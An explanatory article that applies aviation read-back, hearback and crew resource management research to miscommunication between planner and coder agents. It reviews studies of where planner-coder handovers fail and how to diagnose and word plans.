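# Read-back and cross-checking from aviation as a repair for miscommunication between planner and coder agents

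## How pilots confirm instructions, and how planner-coder teams work

Read-back is a safety procedure in radio communication. The receiver repeats an instruction to the sender, who checks the repetition before anyone relies on it. Pilots and air traffic controllers do this routinely. Some software tools have a similar handover, in which one language-model agent (a program that calls a language model to carry out a task) writes a plan and another agent turns it into a computer program. The program sometimes differs from what the plan meant, so designers of these teams have reason to look at how aviation handles the problem.

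Suppose a controller tells an airliner to descend to six thousand feet, and the pilot answers, "Descending to five thousand." The controller replies, "Negative, six thousand," and the pilot repeats, "Six thousand." The controller's first call is the instruction, and the pilot's answer is the read-back. The third step is the hearback, in which the controller compares the read-back with the intended altitude. This step is silent, so a busy controller can skip it without anyone noticing. The fourth step is the correction, or a confirmation if the read-back was right. A correction is a new instruction that the pilot can also mishear, so the pilot reads it back too.

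An exchange is a closed loop if it ends only when the sender has confirmed or corrected the read-back. Replying "Roger" would not have closed this loop, because it only acknowledges that the call arrived. The controller would still not know which altitude the pilot had in mind.

Accounts of aviation's habits often mix up this radio rule with a separate cockpit practice. The radio rule goes back to early military and civil two-way radio, where the two parties could not see each other and a wrong number could kill people. In the cockpit, two pilots sitting side by side say aloud what they are changing, acknowledge each other and check each other's entries. Airlines came to teach the cockpit practice as part of crew resource management (CRM), their training in communication, leadership, shared decisions and mutual checking.

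*The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) gives the example of a crew that enters a wrong waypoint, a point on the route, into the flight management computer and flies into the ground. A flawless read-back to the controller would not prevent this, because the crew makes the error after the radio exchange. A careful briefing and spoken verification of entries would probably prevent it. If they don't, a cross-check before the crew executes the entry should catch the error, and if that fails too, someone monitoring the aircraft's position may still notice in time.

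### Where crew resource management came from, and what it achieved

CRM grew partly out of a flight simulator study. In Ruffell Smith (1979), *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors*, airline crews flew a full simulated mission at two levels of workload while researchers recorded their actions, their heart rates and the aircraft's basic parameters. Some crews made far more errors than others, and the average number of errors rose with workload. Heart rate did not account for the rise. Crews also differed in how long they took to make decisions and the order in which they made them, and both seemed related to how well the captain managed the resources on the flight deck. This link is tentative because the study observed captains and did not train them, but it pointed to a factor other than flying skill.

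On 28 December 1978, the captain of United Airlines Flight 173 put his DC-8 into a holding pattern near Portland, Oregon, and spent about an hour on a landing-gear problem. The first officer and the flight engineer hinted repeatedly that fuel was running low. Nobody misheard a number, but the hints did not change what the captain did. The engines flamed out, the aircraft crashed in a suburb, and ten of the 189 people aboard died. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed among the causes the captain's failure to accept input from junior crew members and the flight engineer's lack of assertiveness.

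In 1979, researchers at a NASA workshop traced the human error in most air crashes to failures of communication, decision making and leadership. The name "cockpit resource management" dates from that workshop. United started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981. According to Helmreich and colleagues, the airline modelled the course on a management seminar and had pilots diagnose their own managerial style. Some early courses included a game about ranking survival supplies on the moon. Some pilots called the training "charm school". Later courses focused more on crews than on personalities and tied the lessons to actual flying, and the name changed to "crew resource management". By the late 1990s, Helmreich and colleagues wanted to present the training as error management, because they believed that people will always make errors and that a crew's job is to avoid them, catch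 them or limit the harm.

Evaluations only partly support the claim, made by people in the field, that CRM is one of aviation's great successes. *Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of the training in aviation and found that trainees generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour in the desired direction. A follow-up review, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), covered 28 accounts from aviation, medicine, shipping, nuclear power and offshore oil. Trainees still liked the courses, but the effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, and the reviewers could not establish whether safety had improved. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) found that US naval aviators knew the material and thought it useful, but it found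 no good evidence that the training was affecting the mishap rate.

*How Did Crew Resource Management Take-Off Outside of the Cockpit?* (Havinga, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) noted that reviews had found no clear link between CRM and fewer accidents, and attributed this partly to weak study methods. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026) still treats the effect on safety as undetermined and notes that there are few recent evaluations.

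None of this shows that CRM fails. Airline accidents are so rare, and courses differ so much, that Helmreich and colleagues thought accident rates could not show whether CRM works in any finite period. They trusted line audits more, in which observers join ordinary flights and the crew's jobs are not at stake. Those audits found that crews behaved better after training that included simulator practice and regular refreshers.

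The part of CRM closest to read-back is verifying and acknowledging changes to the programming of cockpit automation. A number of airlines trained pilots to do this, but the audits also found that a significant percentage of the pilots observed on regular flights did not. Helmreich and colleagues suspected that a behaviour can lose its purpose once an airline makes it compulsory. When they asked crews what CRM was, a typical answer was "Training to make us work together better," with no mention of catching errors.

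CRM's reputation is weak evidence that acknowledgements would help software agents. The studies evaluate CRM as a bundle that also includes leadership, assertiveness, stress management and much else, so they can't show how much the acknowledgements contributed. Unlike airlines, developers of agent teams can run the same team on the same task a thousand times, with and without acknowledgements, and count the failures.

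### What a planner-coder team does

A language model takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a prompt that states a role and a task, and a program sends the prompt to the model and uses the answer. A planner-coder team connects several such agents. *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement and includes a case simple enough to follow from start to finish.

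A user gives a requirement in ordinary language, such as "remove all duplicates in the input list." The planner breaks it into smaller requirements and sets out the logical steps to meet them, which determines the algorithm. The coder writes the program from this plan. A third agent, the tester, writes test cases, runs the program on them and reports any failures to the coder. The coder revises the program, and the cycle repeats until the program passes or the computing budget runs out.

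Lyu and colleagues also put the handover into symbols. The plan is *p* = {*R*, *L*}, where *R* is the set of smaller requirements and *L* the list of logic steps *l*₁ to *l*ₘ. The coder turns each step into a block of code, and the finished program is all the blocks together. In this scheme the coder works from *L*. The user's own sentence appears nowhere in the coder's input, so a condition that the planner understood and did not write into a step is lost to the coder. (A developer is free to pass the original requirement along as well. That gives the coder a second text to interpret, which may or may not help.)

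The agents usually share weights, meaning they are the same trained model given different prompts, even though they sound like different specialists. This matters a good deal when one agent has to check another.

Three early planner-coder systems recur in the research. MetaGPT, one of the earliest, uses five agents to develop software from a short user request. Self-Collaboration established the pattern of planning, coding and testing that many later systems adopted. PairCoder adds a navigator agent, which generates several candidate plans and selects one, and it relies on the test cases supplied with the problem to refine the code. Lyu and colleagues ran all three systems on GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. These models are old by 2026, so the systems are more useful as examples of the design than as a guide to current performance.

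Coding agents of 2026 divide the work differently. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a small agent built to show how such agents are designed, and compares it with OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenCode, using a taxonomy by Benjamin Rombaut. All three run on a single loop. On each pass, the program sends the model the task, the standing instructions and a record of previous steps. The model selects a tool, such as one that reads a file, searches the code or runs the tests. The program runs the tool and adds its output to the record, and the loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. Planning and coding both happen within this loop, which doesn't require a plan to be written down and handed over.

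Handovers still happen, though. OpenCode can send different roles to different models. Codex CLI uses a separate model to assess the risk of certain actions. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a general toolkit, lets developers define specialised agents that pass tasks to one another. A single loop also contains a less obvious handover. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the program must resend the context (the text the model works from when it answers) every time. When the context grows too long, Codex CLI and OpenCode have the model summarise it and continue from the summary. A later call then acts on what an earlier call wrote, as a coder acts on a planner's instructions.

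Tests remain the main check in these agents, but Valente's small trial shows how a program can pass them and still be wrong, because tests are evidence only about the cases their writer thought of. Ark solved eight of ten maintenance tasks, and in both failures the code passed every test the agent could see. One task asked for invalid orders to be rejected, and the patch raised the wrong kind of error when a customer record had no identifier. In the other, Ark renamed a function and missed some of the places that used the old name. The trial ran each task once on one small model, so it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

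### A message that arrives and a message that is understood

In the earlier request to "remove all duplicates", the user wanted every element that occurs more than once deleted entirely, so that the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 3, 4. The planner repeated the phrase in its instructions without explaining it, and the coder kept one copy of each element, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Most programmers would probably have done the same. Lyu and colleagues class this as a case of the planner-coder gap, in which the plan is sound but the coder implements something else.

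On the radio, read-back serves in large part to catch words that were lost or misheard. Static covers a syllable, or a pilot who expects five thousand hears five thousand when the controller said something else, and repeating the instruction exposes the discrepancy. The comparison with agents is difficult here because they exchange text, and the coder receives exactly the characters the planner produced. If a summary omits an important condition, the loss happened when the summary was written, before it was sent.

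If the coder repeated the plan word for word, it would return "remove all duplicates", the planner would find a perfect match, and the program would still be wrong. The repetition would only show that the message had arrived. If the coder had restated the plan in other words, such as "keep the first copy of each element and drop the rest", or given its expected output for that short list, the planner could have spotted the misunderstanding. Medicine has a version of this called teach-back, in which the receiver repeats the information in their own words to show that they have understood it.

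Radio read-back may also help a little with errors that have nothing to do with static, since a controller who hears an instruction repeated can realise that the instruction itself was a mistake. But in hearback, the sender compares the repetition with what they meant, and a plan that merely copies the user's phrase doesn't show which meaning, if any, the planner had settled on. Because agents don't face noise or mishearing, read-back can help them only with understanding. Is that enough to catch a misreading when the planner's own words fit both readings equally well?

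## Finding where the planner's meaning is lost

A read-back can repair only errors in the handover from planner to coder. If the plan is wrong, the coder can repeat it faithfully, the planner will confirm it, and the program will still fail. If the coder understands the plan but makes a coding mistake, repeating the plan doesn't help either. So anyone who wants to add a read-back should first find out whether the handover fails. Lyu and colleagues tried to do this for three planner-coder systems by making them fail on purpose, then reading what the agents had passed to one another.

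### Rewording problems until the team fails

A team that can solve a problem should also be able to solve it when it is reworded. PairCoder wrote a correct program for "return the n-th Fibonacci number" but failed on "give back the n-th number in the Fibonacci sequence", because it mishandled an edge case (an unusual input, such as zero or an empty list). To find many such failures, Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4o reword questions by rephrasing a sentence, splitting one sentence into two, merging two neighbouring sentences, or adding a closing sentence based on the question's existing content. The researchers checked 500 of the results by hand and judged that 99.2% had kept their meaning.

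A search program decided which rewordings to pursue. It started from questions that a team already solved, picked one, applied a rewording and ran the team on the new version ten times. If all ten attempts failed, the program recorded a failure and left that question alone. Otherwise it scored the rewording, and a score above zero put the new version back in the pool for further rewording. Let *c*ᵢ be 1 if attempt *i* on the original question passes the tests and 0 if it fails, let *ĉ*ᵢ be the same for the reworded question, and let *p*ᵢ and *p̂*ᵢ be the two plans. The score is then

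mean of (*c*ᵢ − *ĉ*ᵢ) + mean of (1 − cos(*p*ᵢ, *p̂*ᵢ)),

where the cosine is a standard measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. The search therefore favoured rewordings that made the program fail more often, and also rewordings that changed the plan.

The teams failed to solve between 7.9% and 83.3% of the problems they had solved before, depending on the team, model and problem set.

| Problem set | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
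|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short, basic problems) | 7.9% (PairCoder, GPT-4o) | 23.4% (Self-Collaboration, GPT-3.5) |
| HumanEval (short, well-defined functions) | 10.0% (PairCoder, DeepSeek-Coder-V2) | 42.2% (MetaGPT, GPT-3.5) |
| CodeContest (long competition problems) | 16.1% (PairCoder, GPT-4o) | 83.3% (MetaGPT, DeepSeek-Coder-V2) |
| CoderEval (tasks from real GitHub projects) | 26.9% (MetaGPT, GPT-3.5) | 76.0% (PairCoder, GPT-3.5) |

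The largest figure is relative to a low baseline, since MetaGPT with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved only about 15% of the CodeContest problems before the search and 2% after it. PairCoder held up best on three of the sets but badly on CoderEval, which doesn't supply the test cases that PairCoder uses to refine its code. Lyu and colleagues attribute PairCoder's robustness to how it selects among several plans, but the tests evidently contributed too.

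These failure rates are higher than a user would see in everyday use, because the study searched for bad rewordings, and a user who phrases a request once will hit one far less often. Luck probably contributed too. The study's measure, pass@10, counts a question as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A question that a team solves one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing ten more attempts with the same wording (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so some of the "lost" problems may have been barely solved originally. All three models are also old by now.

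### What two developers found in 150 failures

The search found more than 700 failures, and two software developers read the plans and programs for a random fifth of them. They developed categories on a small pilot batch, then sorted the remaining cases independently. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They attributed 113 of the 150 failures (75.3%) to the planner-coder gap, 23 (15.3%) to faulty plans and 14 (9.3%) to ambiguous questions.

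Lyu and colleagues divide the 113 gap cases into five patterns. The most common, at 32.7%, involves core concepts, where the plan uses a term the task depends on, such as "duplicate", without defining it. In another 22.1%, the coder left out a condition. In one of these cases, the task was to add up the numbers' magnitudes and multiply the total by the product of their signs, counting the sign of zero as 0. The planner wrote "calculate the product of signs and sum of all numbers", and the coder didn't include a check for zero.

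Edge cases account for 19.5%. In these, the plan typically included a reminder to handle a case such as an empty substring but didn't specify the result to return. Complex logic makes up 15.9%, with steps such as "sort the coordinates of each row by columns" that combine several operations in one line. The remaining 9.7% involve relational phrases like "at least as much as".

The developers counted all these plans as sound, which seems generous. The plan for the signs question contains nothing false, but it omits a rule the user had given, so a stricter reader could call it faulty. Judging such cases differently would change the 75.3% figure substantially.

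Read-back depends less on how the error is labelled than on what the planner can compare the repetition with. Suppose the coder replies, "I'll multiply the signs and skip any zeros." The planner can spot the mistake if it had worked out the rule for zero and merely left it out of the plan, but if it never considered zero, it would have to go back to the user's requirement. In practice, the planner's meaning is whatever remains in its context when the read-back arrives.

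The method also tilts the count towards the handover. Every question in the search was one that the team had already solved, so problems too hard for the planner never entered the sample. A log of ordinary work on difficult tasks would probably contain more bad plans. The developers also inferred causes by reading, and did not swap out one agent to see whether the failure went away. (The remedy that Lyu and colleagues tested, an extra agent that explains the plan to the coder, repaired some of the faulty plans as well, so its success doesn't settle where the fault lay.)

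### Do newer models still lose the plan?

*Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on current models. Each planner wrote three plans per problem, and many different coders received those same plans along with the original problem. Any difference between two coders in the same column below therefore comes from the coders. Each figure is the percentage of problems that a planner-coder pair solved, out of 175 recent programming-contest questions from LiveCodeBench.

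| Coder | No plan | Plans by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Plans by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Plans by GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7 | 53.9 | 50.7 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.7 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 66.9 |

Both DeepSeek models did much better with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans than with their own, and better than with no plan. This suggests that strong coders don't often misread plans, even when another company's model wrote them. Most small coders also gained a great deal from the same plans. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, went from 24.6% to 50.1%. The small coders still finished well below the strong models, and one, Gemma-3-4B, reached only 26.1%. Misunderstanding may explain some of that gap, but a small model may also understand a plan and be unable to write the program.

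DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's result is harder to explain. Its own plans lowered its score from 65.1% to 56.6%, but GPT-5.6-Sol solved 65.0% of the problems using the same plans. V4.1-Flash may have misread its plans, or the plans may have been bad and GPT-5.6-Sol ignored them, since it could see the original problem and solves about as many without any plan. The second explanation seems more likely because V4.1-Flash carried out better plans well, but these results don't show which is right. The experiment also used short, self-contained problems and switched off the models' optional reasoning mode. On a second set of problems, Code2Bench, the three strong models differed much less.

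On one problem in the study, the failure does seem to lie entirely in the coding. Qwen3-8B wrote a plan with the right strategy but could not turn it into a working program, while Ministral-3-8B, another small model, succeeded with the same plan. The solution needed some tricky modular arithmetic, though, so Qwen3-8B may have lacked the skill to code it, which a read-back would not have fixed.

*Review Beats Planning* (2026) breaks down the causes of failure for a pair of small open models. Over 164 problems, adding a planner made the coder solve 14 that it had failed alone and fail 15 that it had solved. In seven of those 15, the coder followed a suggestion to use a library function but forgot to import the library. In five, it introduced subtle bugs while translating a correct approach into code. The planner caused the other three failures, twice by inventing edge cases and once by "correcting"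 a parameter name that was deliberately misspelled in the problem. So at most five of the 15 resemble the misreadings in Lyu and colleagues' sample, a much smaller share than three quarters, though 15 cases are very few.

Larger tasks bring a different problem, because their plans leave a lot out. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) checked what three coding agents had worked out against a list of what a good plan for each task should contain. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to change the code, 64.5% of those about how to change it, and 41.6% of those about constraints and validation. Codex and OpenCode scored lower and showed the same decline across the three categories. One would expect edge cases and conditions to appear among the constraints, so current agents are still vague where the older coders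 went wrong. *SolidCoder* (2026) calls a planner's failure to consider edge cases the "specification gap" and treats it as a planning problem. An agent that plans and codes in one context can still recover an overlooked detail from the original request.

A coder can also skip a step that it understood. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent under eight versions of its instructions. The standard plan was to find a bug, reproduce it, patch it and validate the patch. Other versions removed, added or reordered steps, or gave no plan at all. Under the standard plan, GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction step. It is unlikely to have misread "reproduce the bug", and it could probably have repeated the plan flawlessly if asked at the start. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced such violations and raised the success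 rate. Liu and colleagues also found that a poor plan did more harm than no plan, which is a reason to check the plan before checking how well the coder follows it.

The gap probably still exists, but with strong models on short problems it seems to account for far fewer than three quarters of failures. The planner's omissions now look like the bigger concern.

### How much other studies attribute to communication

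In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified failures in 1,642 recorded runs of seven agent frameworks. They attributed 44.2% of the failures to system design, 32.3% to misalignment between agents and 23.5% to poor verification. Misalignment covers more than misread plans, since it includes agents failing to track or respond to one another's roles, knowledge or intentions, but it still accounts for only about a third of the failures.

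This is compatible with the 75.3%, because the two studies count different things. Lyu and colleagues started from solvable coding problems and used only three categories, none of them specifically for weak checking. A plan that lacks a rule for zero might well count as a design fault under the other study's scheme. The counts also depend on who assigns the labels. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) relied largely on analysis agents to tag its runs, so it may have missed failures.

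In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents work side by side, each adding a different feature to its own copy of the same software. The agents could message each other. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand. Communication caused 26% of the failures, for instance when a direct question got no answer. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. In the remaining 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other carried on as if it had not been told.

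Read-back deals most directly with the 26%. It might also help with some of the 42%, since restating a partner's plan could make an agent take it into account, but in those cases the agent already had the information and didn't use it. Messages reduced clashes between the two agents' edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. One pair agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed the parameter values that their code had to share. Their exchange would have passed a read-back that covered only file names and line numbers.

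Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied agents that debate a question over several rounds. Of 3,211 failed debates, 94.9% included a failure to recover from an error and 83.4% a failure in how the group reached its decision. (The figures overlap because one debate can have several labels.) Debates differ greatly from planner-coder handovers, but Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 successful debates, a comparison that would have helped the other studies. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both the successes and the failures, so finding one does little to explain why a debate failed. A wrong framing that persisted through the debate appeared in 8% of the successes and 60% of the failures. Similarly, vague plans in failed planner-coder runs are weak evidence that vagueness caused the failures until someone has checked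 how vague the plans were in successful runs.

### Diagnosing one's own logs

Developers will learn more from a few dozen failed runs of their own agent team than from published shares, which come from other people's tasks. The logs need to contain the user's requirement, the plan and everything else the coder had in its context. Runs are best selected by whether the result was right, because a run can finish its task and still have failed. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), negotiating agents slipped into their partner's role in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting, although 93% of all conversations ended in a completed transaction.

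Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, describe a useful way to rerun a failure by freezing an agent's context just before the decision that may go wrong and asking the model for its next action. For a planner-coder team, that point is just before the coder starts writing. The developer can then change one thing at a time. Each version, including the unchanged one, needs several attempts. If the coder succeeds six times out of ten with nothing changed, the original failure was largely bad luck.

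1. **Judge the plan alone.** Someone who has seen neither the program nor the requirement takes an input on which the program failed and works through the plan by hand. For the signs question, the list 3, 0, 2 would do. The correct answer is 0, but the plan also permits 5, because it doesn't specify what to do with zero. A reader who knows the requirement may fill in that rule without noticing, so the comparison with the requirement should come afterwards.

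2. **Give the coder the original requirement as well.** If the program now works, the planner probably left out something that the user had supplied. That should happen with the signs question. It wouldn't with "remove all duplicates", where the user's own sentence has the same ambiguity as the plan. The coder should also try the requirement with no plan at all, in case it is simply ignoring the plan.

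3. **Replace the coder while holding the plan fixed.** The new coder should see only the plan, because a strong model that can also see the requirement may work around a bad plan, as GPT-5.6-Sol may have done. If it succeeds, the plan contained enough information and the original coder was at fault. If several different coders all make the same mistake, the wording of the plan is the likelier cause.

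*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) shows how much performance the requirement can restore. Two agents each wrote half the functions of a small program from bare headings, one with instructions to store data as lists and the other as dictionaries. A third agent merged the halves. Its merged programs passed 52.7% of the tests when it had only the same bare headings, and 88.9% when it had the full specification, which was about as well as a single agent did with the specification from the start. A list of the clashes between the two halves did not help. But an agent with the full specification may be writing the program afresh, in which case its score is weak evidence about the halves it received. This is why the no-plan control matters. Missing information was also not the only problem. In a separate test, both agents could see the code that set up the shared data, and the pair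 still scored 15.7 points below a single agent.

The results of the three steps point to different remedies.

| Result | Likely source of the failure | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, the plan gives the wrong answer | The planner | Check the plan against the requirement. A read-back would confirm the error. |
| The plan permits several answers, and adding the requirement fixes the program | A detail the planner left out | Pass the requirement along. A read-back helps if the planner still has the requirement in its context. |
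| The plan permits several answers, and so does the requirement | The user's request | Ask the user. |
| The plan gives the right answer, and another coder succeeds | The original coder | Find out whether it misread the plan or made a slip. |
| The plan gives the right answer, and several coders fail in the same way | Wording that models read differently from people | Rewrite the step and add a worked example. |

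If the original coder is at fault, the developer can check whether it misread the plan or made a coding mistake. Before the coder writes any code, the developer asks it what output it expects for the failing input. A wrong answer suggests that the coder misread the plan, which a read-back could have exposed. If the answer is right but the program is still wrong, the coder needs better tests or a stronger model.

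Fifty failures are enough for a rough estimate. If half of them are misreadings, the true share for that kind of work probably lies between 36% and 64%. That is too wide to compare two versions of a prompt, but a developer could conclude from it that the handover is worth fixing.

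## Writing an instruction that can be read back

Fixing the handover starts with the planner's wording, because repeating "remove all duplicates" doesn't settle what it means. For decades, aviation researchers have studied how controllers give instructions, mostly by listening to recordings and counting pilots' errors. Much of their advice is meant to compensate for human forgetting, so that part may not apply to an agent that can reread its instructions.

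### How much to put in one message

For *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, Cardosi (1993) examined 47 hours of tape from eight American centres that control aircraft between airports. The tapes contained 3,576 clearances, which are instructions to turn, climb, change radio frequency and so on, and pilots made only 27 read-back errors. Analysts also counted the separate pieces of information in each clearance. "Fly heading 090" counts as one piece, while "Turn left heading 090" counts as two because the pilot could also turn the wrong way.

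| Items in the clearance | Share of clearances | Read-back errors | Errors per 100 clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 30% | 7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 11% | 3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 6% | 3 | 1.4 |
| 5 or more | 5% | 7 | about 4 |

The error rate doubles between three items and four, but each group had only three errors, so the doubling could easily be chance. The jump at five items is better supported. About 8% of the longest clearances led to an error or a pilot's request for a repeat, compared with 1% to 3% of the others, a statistically significant difference.

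Some increase is inevitable because a longer message contains more items to get wrong. Dividing by the number of items gives an error rate of 0.2% to 0.4% per item for clearances of up to four items, and about 0.7% for longer ones. On these figures, splitting a four-item clearance in two might not reduce errors much, but splitting a six-item one probably would. Cardosi advised controllers to put no more than four pieces of information in an unexpected message. Pilots who are ready for a long message, as they are when they collect their route before departure, may cope with more.

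Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, analysed 51 hours of tape from five centres, recorded in 2006. They counted the topics in each message, such as altitude or speed, which is close to Cardosi's count. They also used a second measure, which they called complexity, that gives a point to nearly every word or digit a pilot has to remember. "Contact Minneapolis Center 118.8" scores six for complexity, where Cardosi would have counted one or two items.

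Pilots left more out of their read-backs as complexity rose, but 98% of the read-backs with omissions lacked only words like "point" or "thousand", which a controller can usually do without. The number of topics had a significant effect on real errors, such as a wrong number, but complexity did not. This suggests that the number of separate things in a message matters more than the number of words, but the evidence is weak because both measures had similarly low correlations with errors (0.11 for complexity and 0.14 for topics).

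Real errors appeared in 4% of the read-backs, compared with under 1% of clearances in the earlier study. The higher rate doesn't show that pilots got worse, because Prinzo and colleagues also counted slang such as "nineteen zip" for 119.0. They recommended at most three topics per message, with route clearances sent on their own. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, kept the limit at four instructions. They also noted that message length mattered less at control towers, probably because pilots who know an airport can predict much of what the controller will say.

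### Pace, format and wording

Flight Safety Foundation's *Studies Investigate the Role of Memory* (1998) describes an experiment by Judith Bürki-Cohen that could isolate the effect of a message's form. Tapes can't do this because controllers and pilots are doing other things at the same time. In the experiment, twenty-four airline pilots listened to recorded clearances with three, four or five items, read them back and set the values on a mock control panel, without a notepad. Some recordings gave numbers digit by digit ("three one zero"), some grouped the digits ("two thirty"), and some did both ("one six thousand, that's sixteen thousand").

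The results supported giving a number twice, but not controllers' belief that grouped numbers were easier to grasp. With altimeter settings, the air-pressure values that pilots enter so that their altitude reads correctly, grouping led to errors or requests for a repeat in up to 13.6% of cases. Grouping seemed to help slightly only with airspeeds. Bürki-Cohen suggests this may be because headings cover some of the same numbers and always came digit by digit, so grouping set the speeds apart.

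Speed of delivery mattered too. In another of Bürki-Cohen's laboratory studies, which Cardosi and colleagues cite from a personal communication, the same controller read the same complex clearances at 156 and at 210 words a minute (a newscaster speaks at about 180). The share of instructions that led to a read-back error or a request for a repeat was 5% at the slower speed and 12% at the faster one.

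Aviation also relies on standard phraseology, a fixed set of phrases that name what each number measures. One controller told an aircraft to turn left to heading 270, and the pilot answered, "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller took both numbers for headings, but the pilot was leaving 31,000 feet for 27,000, and the aircraft came too close to another. Adding the word "heading" or "altitude" would have exposed the mistake. Prinzo and colleagues also recommend that controllers refuse slang, drop filler words and spell out place names, since about two thirds of the requests for a repeat that they looked at involved the name of a place or a control facility.

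Pilots' expectations can also cause read-back errors. Cardosi and colleagues describe a case in which one controller told a crew to expect runway 18 right, and another then cleared them for 18 left. The captain read back "18R". They advise controllers to stress anything that differs from what the pilot expects, for example by giving the runway twice.

This probably applies to language models too. In textbooks and in the code that models learn from, "remove duplicates" nearly always means keeping one copy, so a coder will tend to read it that way. A planner that wants the rarer meaning should mark it as unusual: "Delete every value that occurs more than once, including its first copy."

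### Naming the receiver and the version

Every pilot on a radio frequency hears every call and has to pick out the ones that begin with their own call sign. Cardosi and colleagues studied 386 reports of communication problems that pilots and controllers filed voluntarily between 1991 and 1996. Similar call signs were the most common contributing factor, cited in 15% of all reports and in 54% of those where a pilot accepted a clearance meant for another aircraft. Flights from different airlines can have the same number, or two flight numbers can have the same digits in a different order, such as "four thirty-two" and "three forty-two". At an airline's hub, many call signs also share the airline's name.

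On tapes of ordinary traffic, however, similar call signs coincided with at most 6% of miscommunications. People mainly report errors that had consequences, so similar call signs seem to be a leading cause of serious mix-ups rather than everyday slips. In the en route tapes, Cardosi found 29 cases in which the pilot answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used. Nobody corrected 62% of them, and none led to a serious problem, since controllers can also recognise an aircraft by the pilot's voice and its position on the screen. The recommended precautions take little effort. Controllers warn pilots about similar call signs, and those pilots give their own call sign at both the start and the end of a read-back.

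Software normally delivers a message only to the agent it is addressed to, so another agent can't overhear it and act on it unless a developer gives several agents the same transcript. The sender can still choose the wrong address, as Cardosi and colleagues predicted in 1998 for written messages from controllers to cockpits.

*CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) measured how often models make this mistake. Each agent held a coded message and the key to another agent's message. It had to send its own message through a fixed network to the agent with the right key and get the decoded answer back. With 25 agents in a chain, the small model Qwen3.5-4B sent 40% of its messages off the shortest route. The larger Gemma4-31B misrouted 0.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash misrouted none. GLM-5.2, the largest of the eleven models, misrouted 4%, but 45% of its messages were duplicates. Messages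 between one planner and one coder have little chance of being misrouted, so naming an addressee matters mainly when there are several coders.

A version number is useful even with one coder. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that a message can arrive intact and still be incomplete, out of date or attached to the wrong task. Suppose the planner revises the plan after a failed test. The coder may then have both plans in its context, and a correct read-back of the old one looks much like a read-back of the new one. The sample message format in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) includes an identifier for each message and the identifier of the message it answers. With the second identifier, the planner can tell which plan the coder is repeating.

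### What changes when the receiver can reread

Pilots who receive a written clearance can read it when they are ready and check it again later, although they can still misread it. An agent is in much the same position, so speaking speed and digit grouping don't matter. The limit of three or four items has no special significance for an agent either, because it reflects what a person can remember while flying.

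Models also have a limit, but it is higher. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a 2025 benchmark called IFScale, which asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 prescribed words. When given all 500 words, even the best models included only 68%, and most errors were omissions. Kutomanov's own test used rules for replacing one word with another. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, could apply about 37 rules at once with 95% accuracy.

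In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 10 to 160 rules about length, wording and layout. Once there were 80 rules, no model produced a single answer that followed all of them. The models could still have followed most of the rules, since a model that independently followed each one 95% of the time would get all 80 right in fewer than 2% of its answers. But the all-or-nothing score is relevant to coding, because a program can fail over one missed condition. Writing the rules as a list, a table or plain prose made almost no difference. The steps of a plan depend on one another, unlike these rules, so the result doesn't set a fixed limit of 80 for plans. Still, a plan with dozens of conditions is a good candidate for handing over in parts.

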